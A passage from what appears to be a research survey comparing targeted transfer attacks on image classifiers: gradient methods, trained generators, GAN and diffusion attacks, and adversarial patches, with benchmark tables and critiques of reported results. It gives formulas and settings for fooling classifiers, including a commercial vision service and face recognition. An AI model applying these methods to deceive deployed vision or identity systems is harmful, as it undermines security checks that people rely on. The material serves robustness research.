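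With cross-entropy, the attack puts almost as much weight on lowering "wolf", the surrogate's runner-up class, as on raising the target, "airplane". The victim may have a different runner-up, so some of that weight is probably wasted. The logit loss only raises "airplane".

This explanation is an inference, but it fits their finding that Carlini and Wagner's loss, which also lowers the score of the surrogate's top non-target class, did consistently worse than the logit loss. However, some versions of Carlini and Wagner's loss, including AdvGAN's, stop optimizing the target's score once it is the highest, which could also explain the poor result.

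Dividing all the logits by a constant can also keep cross-entropy from stalling. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.9999. Divided by 5, they give it 0.79, which leaves a useful gradient. The Logit Margin attack includes this option. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 14.4% on the seven undefended models that weren't used as a surrogate, about the same as the logit attack's 14.6%.

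### The logit attack against TTP

For the direct comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same ten target classes as Naseer and colleagues. Both attacks had access to the same surrogates, either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets together:

| Budget | Surrogate | Victim | TTP | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
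| 16/255 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 16/255 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP does slightly better than the logit attack with one surrogate and the larger budget. The logit attack is clearly better with four surrogates, and its success drops much less when the budget is halved. With four ResNets, halving the budget lowers success on DenseNet-121 by 6.8 points for the logit attack and 29.7 points for TTP.

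Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP learns clear features of the target class even from one surrogate, so extra surrogates help less. They also suggest that TTP depends on visible patterns of the target, which a budget of 8/255 severely limits. CGNC also lost about half its success on DenseNet-121 when its designers halved the budget.

They don't say whether they retrained TTP for the smaller budget or clipped the output of a generator trained for 16/255. Clipping may not have hurt TTP much, since GAP worked well at one budget after training at another, at least as an untargeted attack.

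They also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 100 photos, using four surrogates from different families. The service listed the target or a similar label for 18% of photos with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. M3D later did better on the same service, but with different photos and targets, and perhaps on a different version.

### A fixed pattern without training

The logit attack can also produce one fixed pattern per target class, without any photos. Zhao and colleagues started from a plain grey image, ran the attack for 300 steps and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photos. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the patterns had these success rates on the network that supplied the gradients:

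| Loss | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.1% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit loss | 65.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% | 4.7% |

Once the pattern exists, attacking another photo only requires adding the pattern to it, which takes even less computation than running a generator. But the success rates are much lower than for patterns tailored to each photo. Learning from real photos also seems to help, since GAP's fixed patterns averaged 52.0% success on Inception v3, although for just ten targets.

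A generator can also transfer much better than a fixed pattern. Yang and colleagues compared a single-target version of C-GSP with UAE, an attack that learns one pattern for all photos. Both were trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos, and targeted "sea lion" with a budget of 10/255. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, C-GSP reached the target on 29.81% of images and UAE on 1.63%. From VGG-19 to VGG-16, two closely related networks, the rates were much closer, at 48.96% for C-GSP and 44.53% for UAE.

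Yang and colleagues found that unseen classifiers could recognise the target in C-GSP's perturbations but not in MIM's. However, they ran MIM for only ten steps. Zhao and colleagues' grey-image patterns, made with 300 steps, look more like the target class with the logit loss than with cross-entropy. Part of the difference between C-GSP and MIM may therefore come from the loss and the number of steps rather than the use of a generator.

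### Later gradient attacks

Most later attacks keep the 300 steps but make it harder for the image to overfit the surrogate. ODI pastes the image onto a random 3D object and renders it from a random viewpoint before computing each gradient. SU attacks the whole image and a random crop together and rewards similar features in both, so that the target pattern also works within parts of the image. According to *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), adding SU to ODI raised average success by 6%.

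Clean feature mixup, or CFM, works inside the surrogate. After certain layers, it randomly mixes the features r of the adversarial image with those of an ordinary photo. In simplified form:

r_mixed = (1 − a) · r(x′) + a · r(x_clean)

The share a is random. If the altered dog photo has to be classified as an airplane, the surrogate might also receive some features of a church. The loss stays high unless the airplane features are strong enough to outweigh them. A pattern that depends on a delicate balance in one layer will often fail when other features are added, so the attack moves towards sturdier patterns.

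The Everywhere attack divides the image into many small regions and puts them together as input for the surrogate, so that the attack covers the whole picture. Networks differ in which parts of an image affect their output most, so a target feature in only one corner, such as a single airplane, might have little effect on the victim. TGAF, a generator, is trained with parts of its perturbation hidden for a similar purpose.

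L2T, short for "learning to transform", began as an untargeted attack. As the attack proceeds, it learns which combinations of image transformations to apply from a pool, whereas DI repeats one kind of transformation with new random settings.

An attacker can also improve an image after the main attack has finished. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes AaF, which fine-tunes the finished image and averages the intermediate results. With cross-entropy loss and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AaF raised success on VGG-16 from 30.5% to 60.2%, close to the 62.7% that Zhao and colleagues got with the logit loss. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, success on VGG-16 rose from 11.3% to 50.3%. The logit attack gained less because it started higher. Its success on DenseNet-121 rose by about ten points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but its success on Inception v3 almost doubled.

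Some researchers still use few steps. GGS, from Niu and colleagues, takes ten steps and averages 20 gradients for each. The gradients come from random points near the current image, and each gradient helps choose the next point. In their test, images made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121 reached the target 28.6% of the time with GGS, and between 0.2% and 5.4% with the eight rival attacks. But GGS computes 200 gradients per image, twice as many as the logit attack that reached 63.3% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Zhao and colleagues also added DI, which basic GGS lacks, so the gap reflects more than the number of steps.

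### What the 2026 benchmark found

Wang and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like photos with a budget of 16/255, and gave the iterative attacks 300 steps. ViT and Swin in the table are vision transformers. The last column averages the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate:

| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average |
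|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Gradient | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| M3D | Generator | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Gradient | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| CFM | Gradient | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| TTP | Generator | 71.1% | 71.8% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
| AIM | Generator | 69.4% | 51.6% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 24.6% | 28.7% |
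| Logit | Gradient | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

L2T beats M3D on every model in the average except VGG-16. M3D beats Everywhere on six of the seven models and has a higher average than the remaining gradient attacks in the table. The spread within each type is larger than the gap between L2T and M3D, so whether an attack is generator-based or gradient-based is a poor predictor of how well it will transfer.

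Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than adapted untargeted ones, and they describe Everywhere as the state of the art. Their results contradict this, because L2T, an adapted untargeted attack, beats Everywhere on all seven models.

They also warn that comparisons across categories may mislead, because the methods aren't mutually exclusive. For example, an attacker could combine CFM's mixing with L2T's transformations and the logit loss, and could in principle start from a generator's output and improve it with gradient steps. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and then testing how well methods from different categories work together.

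Another problem with the comparison between L2T and M3D is that it's unclear which surrogate the generators used. Wang and colleagues say they used ResNet-50 unless they specify otherwise, and they repeat this for the gradient attacks but not for the generators. M3D and TTP both have slightly higher success on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which would be odd if both had trained against this exact ResNet-50. In TTP's original tests with VGG-19 as the surrogate, for example, its success fell by more than half on other model families.

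The generators may have trained on a different network, or on ResNet-50 with other weights. Wang and colleagues point out that newer ResNet weights in the software library torchvision come from stronger data augmentation and are more robust. If the generators trained on the old weights and the test used the new ones, even the ResNet-50 column would measure transfer. Wang and colleagues also don't say which classes TTP and M3D targeted. Each photo in the collection has its own target label, and covering all the labels would have taken hundreds of single-target generators.

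The logit attack's result is just as puzzling. In the benchmark, it reached its target on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, the model whose gradients it used. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its success rate on the surrogate model was 99.6% for Inception v3 and 95.7% for ResNet-152. On VGG-16, its success rate was 22.8% in the benchmark and 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Much of that difference is probably because the benchmark adds only momentum to the attack by default, while Zhao and colleagues also used DI. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against the logit loss itself.

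### When does a generator pay for itself?

Yang and colleagues compared the time per image. An iterative attack has to run the surrogate forwards and backwards at each of its M steps, while a generator runs forwards once:

T_gradient = M · (t_forward + t_backward)

T_generator = t_generator

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MIM took about 130 milliseconds for 10 steps and the logit attack took about 3,900 milliseconds for 300 steps, so both took about 13 milliseconds per step. C-GSP took about 15 milliseconds per image. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the logit attack took about 5,550 milliseconds and C-GSP took about 10.

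Other researchers report similar times for gradient attacks. Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per image for 300 steps. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* gives 2.3 seconds for SU and 2.6 for ODI.

At these speeds, altering 50,000 photos would take the logit attack 54 hours and C-GSP about 12 minutes. This leaves out C-GSP's training, and Yang and colleagues don't report how long that took. If training takes T seconds, the generator becomes faster overall after

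N = T / (3.9 − 0.015) images

The training times in this table are invented:

| Training | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One generator, 2.5 hours | 2,300 |
| One generator, 24 hours | 22,200 |
| 20 generators for 1,000 classes, 24 hours each | 445,000 |
| 1,000 single-target generators, 24 hours each | 22.2 million |

A gradient attack is better for testing a classifier on 1,000 photos with a different target for each, while training a generator is better for making millions of images for a few targets.

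The calculation changes if only successful images count. The logit attack, using Inception v3 as its source model, reached its target with an average of 3.2% of images across Yang and colleagues' six unseen models, so each success took about two minutes. A generator that needed 24 hours of training and then worked almost instantly would start to save time overall after about 700 successes. In Zhao and colleagues' test of transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, each success took only about four seconds, so the same generator would need roughly 21,000 successes to save time.

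Gradient attacks also differ in speed. SU runs the surrogate forwards twice per step, while SI, Admix and EMI, which use several versions of each image, run it at least five times. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks get their higher success from this kind of extra computation, and recommend that future studies report it. Their tables give no running times, so we can't tell how much slower L2T is than M3D.

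### What each kind of attack requires

| | Gradient-based attack | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The photo under attack (CFM also uses other clean photos) | Tens of thousands of photos or more, and for TTP also pictures of the target |
| Training | None | One long run per generator |
| Surrogate during the attack | Required for every step | Not required by most generators |
| New target class | Change the target in the loss | Usually train again |
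| New surrogate | Swap it in | Train again |

Generators do better when they train on more varied data. C-GSP's target success on three unseen models was 9 to 11 percentage points lower when it trained on the 82,000 photos in MS-COCO instead of 1.2 million from ImageNet. A gradient attack doesn't need a training set, because it uses what the surrogate has already learned from its own.

Most generators don't need the surrogate after training, so an attacker could train one on a powerful machine and run it on a much smaller device that couldn't compute 300 gradients per photo. GAKer is an exception because it needs part of the surrogate every time it runs.

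A gradient attack can use a better surrogate as soon as one becomes available, alone or with others, while a generator has to be retrained. This matters because extra surrogates helped the logit attack more than they helped TTP.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Yang and colleagues found the gradient-based logit attack much less successful than C-GSP, a generator. Across six unseen models, the logit attack averaged 3.2% target success from Inception v3 and 8.9% from ResNet-152, compared with 51.1% and 47.0% for C-GSP. However, Zhao and colleagues found the same attack about equal to TTP, another generator.

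The surrogate explains much of this disagreement. When Zhao and colleagues used Inception v3 themselves, the logit attack reached only 2.9% to 5.3% on three other networks. With VGG-16, also a poor surrogate, it reached 13.2% on DenseNet-121. In a different test, TTP reached 45.77% on DenseNet-121 using the closely related VGG-19. It seems a generator can learn transferable patterns even from a surrogate whose gradients on a single photo transfer badly. ResNet-50 is a much better surrogate for gradient attacks, so a comparison that uses only ResNet-50 favours them. But the surrogate can't explain everything, because the logit attack also did badly when Yang and colleagues used ResNet-152, which is from the same broad family as ResNet-50.

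The perturbation budget doesn't explain their disagreement either. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP kept its lead over the logit attack on VGG-16 at 16/255 (61.9% against 4.4%), 12/255 (53.7% against 3.4%) and 8/255 (36.1% against 2.1%). But the smaller budget turned TTP's narrow lead on DenseNet-121 into a deficit, so a test at a single budget can mislead.

It is easy to handicap a gradient attack by running it for too few steps. In face recognition tests against the FaceNet system, Yang and colleagues' generator passed photos off as a chosen person on 65.2% of attempts, compared with 38.8% for DIM, which is MI plus random resizing. They gave DIM 20 steps in their other experiments and don't report a 300-step attack on faces.

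Target classes also differ in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by the probability that the classifier gave them for the original photo, then attacked targets from different places in the ranking:

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

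Cross-entropy looks better when the target is the second most likely class, and much worse when the target is unlikely. A random target usually falls near the middle of the ranking, so results for random targets don't show how an attack performs in the hardest cases.

Target difficulty may also help explain why C-GSP did much worse with 1,000 targets than with eight. In the same two tests, the logit attack's success rate fell from 3.2% to 2.0%. The logit attack has no shared network that could run out of capacity, so its drop suggests that the 1,000 targets were harder on average, though only weakly because both rates are so low.

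An average success rate that includes the surrogate can make transfer look better than it is. In Niu and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI averages 10.92% over nine models, almost all of it from the 98.1% on ResNet-50 itself. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI has a higher average than GGS (10.61% against 9.80%), but on the eight unseen models alone MI averages about 0.03% and GGS about 1.5%.

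Finally, many researchers test adversarial images that can't be saved as ordinary image files without changing them. A program can store a colour value as 127.6, but saving it in a PNG rounds it to 128. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG before testing them. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.5, which is small compared with a budget of 16 but could matter for an attack with a tiny budget. JPEG can change values by more, and it may affect some attacks much more than others, as it did with Tricker and MIG in Awad and colleagues' tests.

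## What changes when the attack is not limited to a small perturbation?

Once an attacker can change an image freely, people have to check what the altered image shows. A dog photo whose colour values move by at most 16/255 still shows a dog, so researchers can count every "airplane" label as a success. Without that limit, a generator could reach the target by drawing an airplane, and the "airplane" label would be correct. Many studies of these attacks check only the classifier's labels, so their success rates may be too high.

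### Searching a GAN for images that a classifier misreads

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes might put stickers on an existing sign. Without the limit, the attacker could make a new sign with a different font or size, as long as people still recognised it. They call an image x an unrestricted adversarial example if

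f(x) ≠ o(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's label and o(x) is the label people would give. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses both labels: a source class s for people to see and a target class t for the classifier to output.

To make such images, they first train a label-conditional GAN called AC-GAN (auxiliary classifier GAN) on ordinary images. A classifier c learns to recognise the classes alongside the generator g. The attacker then leaves the GAN unchanged and searches for noise z that produces a picture of s that f labels t. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

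L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

L₀ is the usual target loss. L₁ keeps the m numbers in z close to a random starting point z⁰, because otherwise every search for a class might end at the same image. L₂ penalizes images that a second classifier, c, doesn't assign to the source class. Suppose the source is 3 and the target is 8. The search could lower L₀ by closing the gaps in the 3, but c would then probably label the digit 8 as well, and L₂ would rise. L₂ works only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume but don't test.

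The search is a white-box attack because it needs the gradients of f. It changes the GAN's input instead of the pixels, and it must be run again for every image.

### What the human labels measured

Since c can be wrong too, Song and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could choose "N/A" if the image didn't seem to belong to any class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

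For the targeted test, they made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. The classifiers under attack had all gone through adversarial training. A second version of the attack also added a small optimised perturbation to the pixels:

| Images | Success, GAN search only | Success with added perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 84.2% | 91.6% |
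| CelebA faces (female or male) | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The percentages are the share of test images that people still assigned to the source class, not target success rates in the usual sense. The classifier apparently gave the target label to every image in the test. The last row has only two classes of face, so its result would be the same for an untargeted attack.

The human check mattered more for some classes than for others. In an untargeted test on two other MNIST classifiers, workers recognised more than 96% of the images meant to be an 8, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of those meant to be a 1. Without human labels, all the unrecognisable 1s would have counted as successes.

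An image can also be recognisable without looking real. When workers had to pick the generated digit from a pair with a real one, they were right 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They spotted PGD images more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when the PGD budgets were large enough to give similar attack success.

Song and colleagues tested transfer on five other classifiers, using only the digits that people had recognised. The GAN search alone caused errors on 4.9% to 22.9% of them, and the version with the added perturbation on 15.1% to 37.0%. These figures count any wrong label, so the targeted rates can't be higher and are probably much lower. The added perturbation could change pixels by up to 0.3, the usual MNIST limit, so much of its extra transfer may come from an ordinary pixel attack.

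### Training the generator itself

Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, avoids the search by training the generator to produce adversarial images directly. The generator and discriminator train as in an ordinary label-conditional GAN, but the generator's objective has an extra term:

L_attack = (1/N) Σₙ I(f(x′ₙ) ≠ t) · J(f(x′ₙ), t)

J is the classification loss for the target, and I is 1 while the attack on an image fails and 0 once it succeeds, so an image already classified as the target adds nothing to the loss, as in AdvGAN. When Tsai left out I, images of 1 and 7 aimed at "2" developed spots at the ends of the digits and began to look like a 2. The discriminator matters more here than in attacks that limit pixel changes, because nothing else in the objective makes the images look real.

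The attack can also start from an existing GAN. On CIFAR-10, two rounds of retraining were enough to lower the victim's accuracy by 12%.

Tsai tested the generators on adversarially trained classifiers from two public challenges. The attacks succeeded 64.20% of the time on MNIST and 61.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.38% and 52.94% for the best PGD attacks listed. Tsai acknowledges that the comparison is a bit unfair, because the PGD attacks had to keep their perturbations small. A PGD attack counted as a success if the classifier gave any wrong label, and Tsai doesn't say whether the generators' attacks had to produce the chosen label. Nobody labelled the generated images, so some of the successes may be digits that people would also misread. Tsai didn't test transfer, and admits that some of the images aren't convincing.

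Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, split the training into two stages. They first train an ordinary label-conditional GAN, then copy its generator and train the copy to attack. For the same noise z and class y, the copy minimises αL_a + βL_d, where

L_a = E[H(f(G_attack(z, y)), t)]

L_d = E‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖₂

Here H is cross-entropy and ρ is small random noise. L_a pushes the image towards the target class, while L_d keeps it close to what the original generator would produce. The second stage has no discriminator. The original generator's output serves as the clean image, so AT-GAN in effect learns a perturbation with a soft limit on its size.

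In tests on four normally trained MNIST classifiers, AT-GAN's success rate was 98.7% to 99.9%, compared with 67.7% to 82.0% for Song and colleagues' search. AT-GAN made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while the search took at least two and a half minutes.

Wang and colleagues criticise the search because the classifier c can give the right label to an image that looks unrealistic to people. AT-GAN has a similar weakness, since changing a few pixels can turn a 4 into a 9. Wang and colleagues mark some of their own example images as unrealistic, but they report no human labelling and don't remove such images from the success rates. They also don't say whether the success rates count only images classified as the target class, although the objective is targeted.

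### From GANs to diffusion models

Later attacks mostly use a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, take one that draws images of a chosen class and leave its weights unchanged. After each step k, they move the unfinished image xₖ slightly towards the target class:

x*ₖ = xₖ + σₖ² · s · ∇ log f(t | xₖ)

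Here σₖ is the noise level at that step and s sets the strength of the push. When the image is finished, the attack uses the classifier's gradient on it to adjust the starting noise, then runs the whole process again. On ImageNet, it repeats this five times.

They argue that a GAN is less suited than a diffusion model to attacks that are not limited to a small perturbation. A GAN turns a short list of numbers into an image in one pass, so a change big enough to mislead the classifier may also change the object. A diffusion model can spread the attack over many small changes to the picture. They found that the GAN search often produced "flipped-label" images, which show the target class itself.

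The table compares AdvDiff with the same kind of search in a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 supplied the gradients:

| Attack | FID without attack | FID with attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN search | 19.3 | 25.4 | 96.8% | 30.8% | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 12.3 | 16.2 | 99.8% | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 12.3 | 22.8 | 99.5% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

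All the success rates count any wrong label, even for the targeted version. The attack raised FID by about 31% for both the BigGAN search and targeted AdvDiff, so AdvDiff's lower FID comes largely from starting with a better image model. The Inception score, another quality measure, does favour AdvDiff, falling by 10% for targeted AdvDiff and 48% for the BigGAN search. But the score relies on a classifier's predictions, so attacks that transfer well lower it, as Dai and colleagues note. They didn't ask people to label the images.

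*ScoreAdv*, by Huang and Tang (2025), is also a targeted attack. It guides a diffusion model towards the target class and adds visual information from a reference image. They tested it on ten models and report higher attack success and better image quality than earlier attacks.

Other attacks start from an existing photo and use the image model to alter it. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, an untargeted attack of this kind, and reported that it consistently outperformed GAN-based generators such as GAP.

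Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), uses Stable Diffusion without the denoising steps. It keeps only the part that compresses a photo into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent code, and decodes it back into an image. The attack changes the code over 150 gradient steps so that the surrogate misclassifies the decoded image. Each step averages the loss over four random resizings and crops and penalises pixel changes above 16/255.

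In untargeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA misled eight unseen models on an average of 88.7% of images. The best rival, a pixel-based attack called BFA, averaged 82.2%, and DiffAttack averaged 45.9%. LTA also seems to exceed its budget of 16/255, because its PSNR averaged 22.3 dB and no image within that budget can have a PSNR below 24 dB. Part of this loss comes from compression, since encoding and decoding a photo without any attack already lowers PSNR to 26.0 dB.

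Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, replace the surrogate with queries to the victim. They encode a photo, add noise to it and let a diffusion model rebuild it in five steps. In their best version, they estimate a useful direction at each stage by making small random changes u to the latent code x:

ĝ = Σₖ [S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)] / (qη) · uₖ

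S is the victim's log-probability for its most likely wrong class, η is the size of the changes, and q is the number of changes. The estimate moves towards changes that raise S. This method is also untargeted, because the most likely wrong class can change during the attack.

With up to 720 queries per image, the method reduced the average accuracy of eleven victim models to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for APA-GC, the best attack without queries. Its FID was also lower, at 59.6 against 72.0. But access to the victim's probabilities is a big advantage, so the result doesn't show that the method would transfer better.

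Chen and colleagues' attack also outperformed Latent-HSJA, a query attack that *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) introduced for the GAN StyleGAN2. With 720 queries, their attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.3%, while Latent-HSJA reduced it to 39.4%. But Latent-HSJA uses only the victim model's label, and they ran both attacks in the same diffusion model, so the results don't compare GANs with diffusion models.

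Attacks built on pretrained image models have an advantage over AT-GAN and Tsai's method because the attacker doesn't have to train anything and can switch to a better image model when one appears. But they take longer to generate images. AdvDiff needed 9.2 seconds, apparently per image, while AT-GAN made thousands of much smaller images per second. The diffusion attacks haven't yet shown an advantage over GANs for targeted transfer, because their best transfer results are untargeted.

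### Do less realistic images transfer better?

AT-GAN transferred less well than some rival attacks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the rivals' images may transfer better because they are less realistic. They didn't test this, and their own results don't consistently support it. The table gives success rates on a model that the attack hadn't used:

| Images | Victim's training | PGD | Song and colleagues' search | AT-GAN |
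|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 97.5% | 23.8% | 65.3% |
| Digits | Adversarial | 4.1% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| Clothes | Ordinary | 84.7% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Clothes | Adversarial | 14.6% | 30.3% | 15.2% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 18.3% | 9.6% | 63.7% |
| Faces | Adversarial | 4.1% | 38.8% | 17.6% |

PGD's noisy digits transfer better to an ordinary classifier than AT-GAN's cleaner ones, but on faces AT-GAN transfers more than three times as well as PGD. Wang and colleagues consider the search's faces less realistic than AT-GAN's. The search does worst on ordinary classifiers and best on adversarially trained ones.

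LTA gives better evidence, because Shaar and colleagues changed one setting at a time, and their results show that realism and transfer can conflict within a single attack. Smoothing the latent code raised PSNR from 19.9 to 23.0 dB but cut average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. Running the attack for more steps improved transfer but reduced image quality.

The same study shows that the rule fails between attacks. Eight people looked at single images and judged whether each was original or modified:

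| Attack | Judged original | Average success on unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 45.9% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 46.2% |
| LTA | 19.0% | 88.7% |

Images from GI-FGSM, a pixel-based attack, look as suspicious as LTA's but transfer only about half as well. DiffAttack's images transfer about as well as GI-FGSM's and look far more natural. As with MI and DI, more visible damage doesn't guarantee better transfer. The kind of damage probably matters more, and LTA's changes are smooth and follow the object in the photo.

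Unrestricted attacks can also appear to transfer because they have changed what the picture shows. If a picture that should show a mushroom shows the target class instead, every good classifier will give it the target label. A researcher who counts only labels will record excellent transfer, although no classifier has made a mistake. This may explain part of the BigGAN search's lead over targeted AdvDiff on the unseen models in the earlier table, since Dai and colleagues found many flipped-label images among its results. Before testing transfer, Song and colleagues avoided the problem by removing images that people didn't recognise.

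### Visible patches

A patch attack limits the area of the change instead of its strength. It replaces one small region of a photo and leaves the rest alone. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a generator to make patches meant to blend into the scene and make the classifier output a class the attacker chooses.

They call it a conditional GAN that takes a photo and a target class as inputs. In the method they describe, however, the generator G receives only a seed patch δ, a small starting picture, and there is no discriminator. The target class enters through the loss, as in AdvGAN, and the photo x determines where the patch goes. The generator minimises the sum of three losses:

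L_adv = −log p(t | x ⊕ G(δ))

L_patch = ‖G(δ) − δ‖²

L_perc = ‖φ(G(δ)) − φ(δ)‖²

Here ⊕ means placing the patch on the photo, and φ stands for the features of a frozen VGG-16 network. The first loss pushes the classifier toward the target label, and the other two keep the patch's pixels and features similar to the seed's.

To place the patch, they use Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that matter most for a class. It works on the feature maps Aₖ in the last convolutional layer of a surrogate ResNet-50:

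1. For each map, average the gradient of the target's logit over all N positions: αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂z_t / ∂Aₖ(i, j).
2. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).
3. Enlarge the heatmap to the size of the photo and centre the patch on its highest point.

If the target is "airplane", the patch goes where the surrogate already finds the most support for an airplane. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the position made a large difference:

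| Classifier | Grad-CAM | Centre | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.79% | 0.00% | 2.21% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.65% | 90.46% | 29.41% |
| Swin-B/16 | 99.22% | 59.77% | 6.35% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.32% | 95.73% | 0.53% |
| ViT-B/32 | 28.67% | 79.38% | 7.56% |

Kazoom and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM placement works best, but placing the patch at the centre worked better on the two ViT models. With 64 by 64 patches, however, Grad-CAM placement was best on every model and always exceeded 99%.

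Target success rose quickly with patch size. These results are for a ResNet on ImageNet photos of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Patch size | Share of the photo covered | Target success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.1% | 5.45% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 67.54% |
| 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 93.79% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 99.98% |
| 128 × 128 | 32.7% | 100.00% |

The largest patch covers a third of the photo. If it contains a recognisable picture of the target class, the photo shows two objects, and the classifier isn't clearly wrong to name the object in the patch.

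### Does realism help the patch attack?

Kazoom and colleagues also trained the generator without some of the losses. The figures below are for 64 by 64 patches with Grad-CAM placement:

| Losses | Target success |
|---|---|
| L_adv | 71.55% |
| L_adv + L_patch | 74.11% |
| L_adv + L_perc | 75.21% |
| All three | 99.98% |
| L_patch + L_perc | 29.08% |

They conclude that the three losses complement each other. But it's odd that each realism loss adds about 3 points on its own and the two together add 28, since both have nearly the same objective. The last row is also odd, because neither realism loss favours the target class and chance would give only 0.1%. Perhaps the seed patch already resembles the target.

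Some of the figures also conflict. In this test, patches in a random position reached the target 97.91% of the time with all three losses, but the main results give 57.91% for what seems to be the same model and patch size. For patches in the centre, the figures are 99.88% and 53.88%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that realism losses make the attack stronger.

Kazoom and colleagues count a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people judged that it blended naturally into the scene, without unnatural colours. This is a reasonable test of appearance, but it doesn't test whether people notice that someone has altered the photo. They don't report how many patches people rated or how many passed. They also say they measured SSIM and LPIPS, but give no values.

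### The black-box claim and the baselines

Training the generator requires a gradient through the victim model, or an estimate of one from queries, because L_adv uses the victim's own probability for the target class. Kazoom and colleagues don't describe such an estimate, and they call the attack purely black-box because Grad-CAM uses a surrogate. The near-perfect results on convolutional networks and vision transformers therefore don't show transfer to unseen models. Showing transfer would require training a generator on one classifier and testing its patches on the others.

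The paper compares its 99.98% target success with 97.60% for PatchAttack, 95.0% for PS-GAN, 94.57% for G-Patch and 11.31% for the original Adversarial Patch. The comparison mixes white-box and black-box attacks, includes an untargeted one, and doesn't specify which classifier or target classes each attack faced. The paper also lists an overall attack success of 99.83% for its own method. If attack success means any wrong label, as the paper defines it in one place, it can't be lower than target success. The two numbers match results for two different models, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B/16. The lead over PatchAttack is only 2.4 points, so differences in the test conditions could easily account for it.

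## What do makeup attacks on face recognition show when all three goals are measured?

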